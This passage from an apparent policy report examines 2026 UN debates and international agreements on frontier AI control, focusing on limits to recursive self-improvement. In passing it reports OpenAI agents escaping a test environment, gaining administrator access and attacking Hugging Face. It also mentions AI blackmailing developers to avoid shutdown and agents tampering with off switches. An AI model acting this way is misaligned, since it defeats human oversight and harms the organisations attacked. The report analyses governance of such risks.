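The panel published its preliminary findings in June 2026, shortly before the first Dialogue. According to the United Nations, it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The words "on its own" put loss of control beside misuse in a document written for every UN member. The panel's mandate also leaves governments to decide how much evidence they need before they act, which is the "evidence dilemma" described earlier.

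The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, spoke there about what would happen if AI's abilities kept growing. The United Nations quotes him as saying that this sounded like science fiction but was "a real possibility", and could alter the balance of power in the world. His point about power is close to the argument that a self-improving AI could give its owner power that others cannot check.

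Some participants wanted firmer results than a discussion could produce. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, had asked for minimum safeguards that would bind companies. The safeguards in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* include disclosing risks before deployment, independent audits and organised attempts to make a system misbehave. All three concern high-risk systems being prepared for release to users. Unless "deployment" includes internal deployment, they would not cover a laboratory that used its new model only to build the next one.

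Guterres later said that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

### Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the strongest warning by a senior UN official in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. He said he shared the concern of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and he called for "cast iron guarantees" that the technology is safe. He also promised to press companies to reduce the risks (Farge, 2026, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*).

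Türk told the Council that an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, according to Kumari in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*. OpenAI already had such a system by that criterion, since its agents had escaped their test environment in July. But a weak model can escape if the environment is badly built, and a much stronger one may stay inside because it has no reason to leave. The criterion is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop and investigate than for measuring how powerful a model is.

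*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in the companies' supply chains, to agree on red lines. Including the supply chains would give a say to countries with no frontier laboratory of their own, such as the Netherlands, home to the chip-machine maker ASML. Türk also asked for independent verification, which such countries could help to provide.

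The speech was rather vague about the danger. When journalists asked about it, a spokeswoman said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. According to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, she cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. That attack didn't involve a self-improvement loop.

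### His letter, and the request to limit self-improvement

A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked the states with frontier AI companies to verify what those companies' models can do, make human rights due diligence compulsory, and require the companies to report serious incidents. Due diligence means that a company looks for ways its products could violate people's rights and acts on what it finds.

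Türk welcomed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development but wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He addressed the United States and China in particular, because a company could otherwise gain by working under the weaker rules. The letter also asked for common safety standards, independent monitoring and outside technical checks of AI that can act autonomously, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published by Mesazhi as *Shefi i OKB-së për të Drejtat e Njeriut thirrje për veprime*.

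Brakel writes that Türk also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement until the research to make it safe has been done. The accounts of the letter by UN News, Anadolu and AFP, in *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), don't include this request. Journalists may have left it out because it is technical, or Türk may have made it elsewhere. Brakel, who campaigns for such limits, had good reason to notice the request and also to emphasise it. If Türk made the request, it would be the most direct one by a UN official for a limit on self-improvement, but it would not be a position that UN member states have adopted.

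As High Commissioner, Türk can investigate, advise and criticise, but he cannot order a state or company to do anything. He also lacks the support of important governments such as the United States and Russia, which both opposed the second term he began in October.

His approach has one legal advantage over a new AI treaty because human rights treaties already exist. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to protect the right to life, which includes some protection against dangerous private companies. The United States has ratified it, while China has only signed it. A government that let a company build something it knew could kill large numbers of people might therefore already be breaking its obligations. This argument is untested for self-improving AI, and a court would need much better evidence of the danger than exists now. The Covenant also doesn't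 provide a threshold, a waiting period or an inspector.

### What four speakers asked the Security Council to do

The Security Council met on 23 September 2026, under France's presidency, two days after the scientific panel published its brief on loss of control. Stanciuc reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) that this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

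Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three main threats as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for frontier AI to be licensed. That goes beyond the panel's non-prescriptive mandate, so it is best read as his own opinion.

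A common definition would settle disputes such as the one between California and OpenAI over how many incidents show a loss of control. It would also let governments compare companies' records.

Sam Altman of OpenAI stressed that advanced AI must stay under "meaningful human control". Diplomats had previously used the phrase mostly for weapons, and Altman applied it to AI in general without saying which decisions must stay with people. He also proposed that companies not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This would be a real limit on self-improvement if someone outside the company judged the evidence. Otherwise, OpenAI would judge it internally, as its safety policy already provides.

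Altman also asked for common standards to measure AI's capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and the operators of power grids or water systems to warn one another about new weaknesses. He argued that the most important decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". The standards OpenAI proposed that month left out compulsory licences, so he and Bengio differed on that point.

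Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to the argument about self-improvement when he warned of a loss of control if capabilities accelerated faster than developers could control them. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that his first proposal to the Council was for "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested evaluation systems that keep up with the technology, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

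A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be relatively easy to agree on because most states have already given up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids them however they are made. A new ban could still matter if it required AI developers to stop their models from helping to develop them, but it would not limit self-improvement. Amodei's proposals on testing are more relevant to self-improvement, since governments would need a trusted way to measure models before they could agree on a limit.

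Clément Delangue of Hugging Face disagreed with the others, telling the Council that the biggest risk was "asymmetry", when a few companies or countries have powerful AI and everyone else does not. He recommended open-source models as a remedy and criticised "fear-based narratives". As evidence, he cited the July attack, when his company defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

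This is a serious argument against some safety rules, since a model that refuses to discuss hacking may refuse defenders as well as attackers. But those rules restrict what a finished model will do for its users, while a limit on self-improvement restricts how a company develops its next model. Hugging Face could have defended itself just as well under a waiting period like the one Amodei later proposed. Delangue also has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because he runs a platform for them, and the other two executives have commercial interests of their own.

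### How governments replied

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He asked states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). Taken literally, his principle would limit the pace of self-improvement, though it doesn't mention self-improvement by name. He gave no measure of how fast AI or people's ability to manage its risks is developing.

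Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. Britain will make AI a central subject of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

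Russia's representative, Alexander Repkin, also treated human control as the main way to reduce AI's risks. But he wanted each state to choose its own controls, and any international talks to be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia could therefore support a declaration on human control without accepting any outside check on its actions. Altman's demand for common standards also refers to human control, but it would require nearly the opposite of Repkin's approach.

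China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also wanted the international community to "attach equal importance to development and security".

The United States rejected both a pause and global regulation. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he wanted to encourage AI and "not rein it in", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" and told the Council that it should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise.

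Barrot and Kratsios started from a similar problem, that governments don't understand frontier AI well enough. Kratsios concluded that governments should learn more before they regulate, while Barrot concluded that development should not move faster than their understanding. Which approach is better depends largely on whether governments could still correct a mistake later. If they could, waiting to regulate does little harm. But if self-improvement can quickly put AI beyond human control, governments that follow Kratsios's approach could be unable to intervene even with well-trained experts.

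RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development. A binding resolution on AI developers could not pass because the United States was opposed and held a veto.

### The Bridgetown call

Government interest was nevertheless growing quickly. At the Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By late November, 32 states had signed a Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, and a separate declaration from Paris had its own signatories.

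The UN and Barbados tried to build on this with a summit in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital, on 23 November. It ended with an appeal to UN members to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres lists its intended contents:

- shared safety measures and common ways to test AI;
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements;
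- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for countries that can't put these measures into practice alone.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he told journalists before the summit. Guterres likewise wanted national approaches that work together, not a single model for every country.

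Such a framework could still have some effect. If many governments used the same tests, a company could be tested once and show the result to all of them, and governments could refuse to buy untested models. But the framework would change nothing at the laboratory whose agents run 90 per cent of its experiments if that laboratory were in a country that ignored it. Even in a country that adopted it, evaluators would test the laboratory's research agents only if "advanced models" included those the company uses internally.

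Guterres also said in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which is almost the same as Barrot's principle. By that standard, development was already too fast in July, when OpenAI's agents operated for days before the company stopped them. Nothing in the reported contents of the framework would slow development down. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, apparently the Finnish-Norwegian one.

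Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, by November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold them to that date. The appeal is political, and it is unclear which states have formally joined it. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, although organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. The newspaper also warns that such talks can take a long time. Shortly before the summit, the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, where the term "meaningful human control" began, were extended again, to 2028.

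### Why many countries put access first

For many governments in Bridgetown, the more urgent problem was having too little AI and too little ability to test the AI they import. Somalia's president had made a similar point at the Security Council in 2025, when he asked for both international regulation and equitable access, as allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate* reports. At the same debate, Pakistan said AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly".

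These countries face the risks with far fewer defences. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An AI agent can attack banks in either group. Models can also be less safe in languages with little training data. In a second brief, on AI capacity, published just before the summit, the scientific panel encouraged countries to test systems in their own languages to find where they fail.

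Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, which several countries would share. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. No donor had been named by the end of the summit. At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if none of it went on buildings, electricity or staff. That is about enough for one cluster that could complete a single frontier training run in a month, and dozens of countries would have to share it.

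A limit on self-improvement need not prevent wider access to AI. A hospital in Barbados can use the models of 2026 whether or not AI agents are designing those of 2028. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the summit that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety" and also that it should spread faster in poorer countries. The demands for limits and for wider access conflict more over which countries may catch up in building AI. A cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft would stop everyone from training larger models, including countries that have never trained one, while today's leaders kept their existing models and expertise. Countries that want to build AI themselves may reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to existing models or a share in running the inspections.

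Access and human control are most compatible in testing. A country that can evaluate a model itself doesn't have to trust the developer's claims, and its experts could later help verify an international limit.

Mottley also wanted some control over AI systems that others build. An interviewer asked her whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the switch should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would give Barbados control over AI that its hospitals or ministries use, but it would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a data centre abroad, because that agent would not be running on anything Barbados had bought.

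## What have governments and companies signed?

Governments and companies reached four agreements in autumn 2026, none of which is a treaty. In Paris on 9 November, two weeks before the Bridgetown summit, several AI developers signed a declaration committing to have a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The other three are a call for control of frontier AI led by Finland and Norway, an accord between President Trump and six technology companies, and an agreement between the United States and China to discuss AI and warn each other about incidents.

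### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on loss of control. The call's main principle is that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." This principle applies to all AI, although the rest of the text is mostly about frontier models.

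The leaders didn't define these words, so the hypothetical laboratory could claim to satisfy them even though its agents run 90 per cent of the experiments. Its manager approves every large training run and could refuse, and the principle doesn't require her to understand the agents' reasons.

The leaders then make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
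- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is odd, because a company can require a test in its own protocol and remove it a year later. Only a law would make testing mandatory in the usual sense. Testing before deployment also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

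The leaders repeat a warning from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than people can manage its risks. This is part of the argument about self-improving AI, but the leaders don't mention the feedback loop that would cause the acceleration. They also don't ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times notes in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times (2026), which also notes that the call isn't binding and sets no capability thresholds. By late November, 32 states had signed.

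### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people for the Paris meeting, many of them by video. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Two published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The three added governments had taken part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026),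 so they may have signed later.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face are on both lists. The United States didn't sign, even though Bessent attended, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't. This difference in wording has little practical effect because no version specifies who would verify what.

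The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore refuse an evaluation that it considers disproportionate, or keep its existing restrictions on evaluators. The invented laboratory could keep this promise by letting outsiders test its finished models, without ever showing them how its agents choose experiments.

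In a stricter clause, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's lifecycle and with independent evaluation. This depends on governments having such standards. The EU has some in its AI Act, but the US government, which is best placed to regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did not sign the declaration and has left the standards largely to the companies.

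### What the shutdown promise covers

The developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down their models' operations, "including during training and internal use". This is the clause most relevant to self-improvement, because a self-improvement loop would run inside a company before any product went on sale. The company would need a reliable way to stop its agents in the middle of their research.

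The promise covers only operations within the developers' control. That limit is reasonable, because a company can't switch off a model that others have stolen or downloaded, but those may be the copies that people most need to stop. An agent with administrator access to the company's computers might also be able to interfere with the off switch. OpenAI's agents obtained that kind of access on one research cluster in July.

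The developers must have a switch that can stop a model, but they don't say when they would use it, and no level of ability or type of behaviour obliges them to. OpenAI's main problem in July was that it didn't understand soon enough what its agents were doing. The declaration partly addresses this by recognising the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and protecting internal researchers who report problems.

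An auditor could check the promise without defining self-improvement. The auditor would ask the laboratory, with no advance notice, to stop a real training run, and would also need to find out whether the agents can edit the software that stops them.

### Does the declaration lack teeth?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power. She also notes that the companies agreed no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

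An older agreement supports CeSIA's criticism. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but don't repeat this promise. They say more than the Seoul companies did about shutting down models in internal use, but less about when to stop developing or deploying a model.

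The French presidency's account also makes some commitments sound firmer than they are. According to ABC Color, policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, but in the declaration they only "recognize the need" for laws that do this. The signatories commit in general terms to reporting incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

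The governments do make one specific promise that could help uncover violations, which is to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee who knew that a company's shutdown switch didn't work could tell a government, although the declaration doesn't say what the government would do next. American employees might have to approach a foreign government, since their own didn't sign.

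### The White House accord

The White House accord has more of the leading American developers as signatories than the Paris declaration, but no foreign governments. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes its main provisions.

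Each company promises four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

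The companies also say their controls will ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise is unusually direct, since a company can meet most of the others by setting up a team or a committee. OpenAI's agents would have broken it in July.

The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. At the invented laboratory, the control might be that the manager signs off on every large training run. If she does, the control is operating as intended. An auditor could object that her signature means little, but the accord contains no outside standard to support the objection.

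Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Reports under the four layers go to the board, and the companies don't have to report incidents to the government, the public or one another.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which has no legal meaning. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may later make sense. Even now, a company that publicly promised these controls but didn't introduce them might be open to a complaint under US consumer law, which prohibits deceiving customers.

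The term "super intelligence" (SI) in the accord's popular name is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. In US government documents, the term can therefore include an ordinary chatbot. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence use the word to mean AI far beyond human ability, so an American official who promises safe "super intelligence" may not be addressing their concern.

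### The US-China dialogue

The agreement between the United States and China is known mainly from the two governments' separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, however, refers to AI throughout the passage on the dialogue.

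The channel should let either government warn the other quickly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents from one country broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other, the first government would need some way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

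A warning between governments also depends on companies telling their own government in time. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing reliable to tell the Chinese government during those days.

Earlier in November, Bessent had raised expectations of something broader. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times quotes the same remarks.

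Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials described only one new result, which was about military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In his wording, the AI makes the decision and a person is "involved", which could describe a soldier who presses the fire button when a computer says to. The word "major" may also allow AI to act autonomously in smaller operations.

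The Chinese account is broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That would include civilian AI, but it is a general proposal by Xi, not a promise by both leaders. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account extends that principle to other weapons but replaces "control" with the weaker "involved".

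Neither account mentions an agreed test for AI models, a definition of an incident or a rule on self-improvement. The leaders' next chance to settle these is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government opposes international control of AI but is willing to sign international agreements about it. In February 2026 the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "the rejection of global governance" as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty". According to Interfax-Ukraine, on the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any globalist regulation and anything else that could control or restrain AI. He also said that AI had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

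Four days earlier, the United States and nine other countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to secure the supply chains and infrastructure behind advanced AI. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the other signatories included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. So a government can support American plans for building AI and still ask for more international oversight than the United States will accept.

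The United States took a similar position before the proposals of 2026, when it refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson considered the statement so vague that it did almost nothing for safety. Britain also refused, saying the statement was not clear enough about global governance. But Britain is on the Dutch list of November 2026, which suggests that more specific promises can persuade some governments, though they did not persuade the United States.

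Competition with China is a large part of the American position. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week. This policy would be hard to combine with a limit that slowed American laboratories, unless the limit slowed Chinese ones equally and American inspectors could verify it.

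The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on developers to keep AI under human control and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai.

Supporting a cooperation organisation doesn't commit China to inspections, since such a body could share technology, train officials and write standards without examining a Chinese laboratory. In its 2023 initiative, China also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI, an implicit criticism of American chip controls. China might therefore prefer a body that eases those controls to one that checks limits on self-improvement. Its absence from the call's launch and from the Paris declaration is consistent with this preference,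 since neither text was negotiated at the UN, but doesn't prove that the preference was the reason.

### The four agreements compared

The table uses the published texts where they exist and the two governments' accounts for the US-China agreement.

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris declaration | White House accord | US-China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A general principle for all AI | Loss of control is a risk to evaluate | Models should behave as intended | People involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent |
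| Self-improvement | Not named | Not named | Not named in the four layers | Not named in either account |
| Independent evaluation | Requested, with sufficient access | Promised "where appropriate" | Promised, but no common auditor | Exchange of testing practices expected |
| Incident reports | Shared reporting requested | Promised in general terms | Reports to the company's board | Channel agreed, "incident" undefined |
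| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut models down | No specific promise | Not mentioned in either account |
| Enforcement | None | Depends on national authorities | None, though a law may follow | None announced |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris declaration and the White House accord. If the invented laboratory had signed both, it would need a working shutdown switch, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are real changes, but its agents could still run 90 per cent of the experiments, and its manager could still approve training runs she can't judge.

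The argument that AI should extend what people can do is almost absent from these agreements. The closest match is a White House statement that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes alongside the accord. The statement praises American technology but doesn't specify which decisions people should keep. Brynjolfsson's concern that workers could lose their bargaining power doesn't appear in any of the four agreements.

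### Why is self-improvement missing?

The simplest explanation is that governments were reacting to the summer's incidents. It also has the best support, because it rests on the wording of the agreements. The Finnish-Norwegian call mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. The White House accord refers explicitly to hacking, and the Paris declaration to "AI control incidents". None of the incidents required a self-improvement loop, so a text meant to prevent a repeat didn't have to mention one.

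Timing may also have played a part, but only for the Finnish-Norwegian call, which came out three days before the campaigners' Statement on RSI 2026. The Paris signatories had more than six weeks to consider the statement. AI Safety Connect, one of the groups that published the statement, also signed the Paris declaration, according to the Canadian list. At least one signatory therefore knew about the request and was willing to sign a text without it.

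Negotiators may also have avoided the term because nobody agrees on what it means. That would be a good reason to leave it out of a binding law but a weaker one for a political declaration, since the same leaders referred to "capability thresholds" without naming any and to "control" without defining it. They could have expressed concern about self-improvement in the same way.

The companies' commercial interests could also explain the omission. A limit would affect how Anthropic and OpenAI develop their next models, and the many qualifications in the Paris clause on evaluation suggest that someone wanted to protect the developers' freedom. But both companies had publicly raised the issue themselves. People still set the priorities in their current research, so the companies could have signed a sentence against fully autonomous self-improvement without changing how they work.

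American opposition is a plausible explanation for the White House accord and the talks with China, but it explains less about the other two agreements, which the United States didn't sign. Their drafters may have left out a limit in the hope that Washington would join later, since both texts remained open to new signatures and Bessent was at the Paris meeting. There is no direct evidence for this motive.

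Finally, the drafters may have thought that broader terms already covered self-improvement. The Paris signatories want evaluations to focus on risks from "growing autonomy", and the developers' shutdown promise includes training and internal use. An institution like the one the Finnish-Norwegian call suggests could treat the automation of AI research as a capability threshold. Governments that want to limit self-improvement could argue for that reading without changing either text, but a company that disagreed could point out that it isn't written in either one.

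## What international body is proposed, and does it need the United States and China?

Without the United States and China, an international AI body could assess the science and write safety standards, but it couldn't inspect most frontier laboratories or hold them to a limit on self-improvement, because those laboratories are in the two countries. Whether either government would accept inspectors depends on what it expects to gain from a race and whether it could find out in time that the other was cheating.

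### Five functions and four models

The Finnish-Norwegian call asks UN members to explore a new institution but leaves its form open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, according to DCNews, which cites Politico. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also compared the proposed body to the IAEA. According to Infocom, Støre also wants the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency to take up the subject, since he considers them more focused than the UN.

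An AI body could have several functions, and some need the two powers much more than others.

| Function | Who could perform it | What is possible without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A scientific panel | Most of the work, using published research |
| Set standards | An agency or a network of national institutes | Standards for AI sold in member countries |
| Inspect | An agency like the IAEA, or the parties to a treaty | Inspections in member countries only |
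| License | National regulators that recognise one another's licences | Licences for models sold in member countries |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | The UN, an agency or a treaty council | A meeting without the governments best placed to act |

The UN's scientific panel already performs the first function. It depends heavily on what companies publish, so it can't independently establish how much research their agents do.

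Under national licensing with mutual recognition, each government would license developers in its own territory, and other governments would accept the licence if they trusted the regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation. The organisation would be modelled partly on the UN's aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In aviation, the United States can refuse new services by a country's airlines if that country's safety regulator falls short of international standards.

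A certifier of this kind would check whether a government supervises its laboratories properly, while an inspector from an IAEA-style agency could visit the hypothetical laboratory and ask the manager why she approved a training run.

Yoshua Bengio wants frontier AI to be licensed, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are, and its developers to carry liability insurance. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he also said that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. A licence with these requirements would apply before a laboratory could use a new model for its own research.

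A treaty among a few states could start with the two most important ones, the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does. Scher and colleagues expect the draft's Executive Council to admit other states that are powerful or have leverage over AI development, but they would keep the council small so it can respond quickly.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA, founded in 1957, develops safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article II of its Statute requires it to ensure "so far as it is able" that its assistance doesn't further any military purpose. A country's duty to open all its nuclear sites comes mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, not from joining the agency.

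The NPT is a bargain between unequal parties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

Each country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

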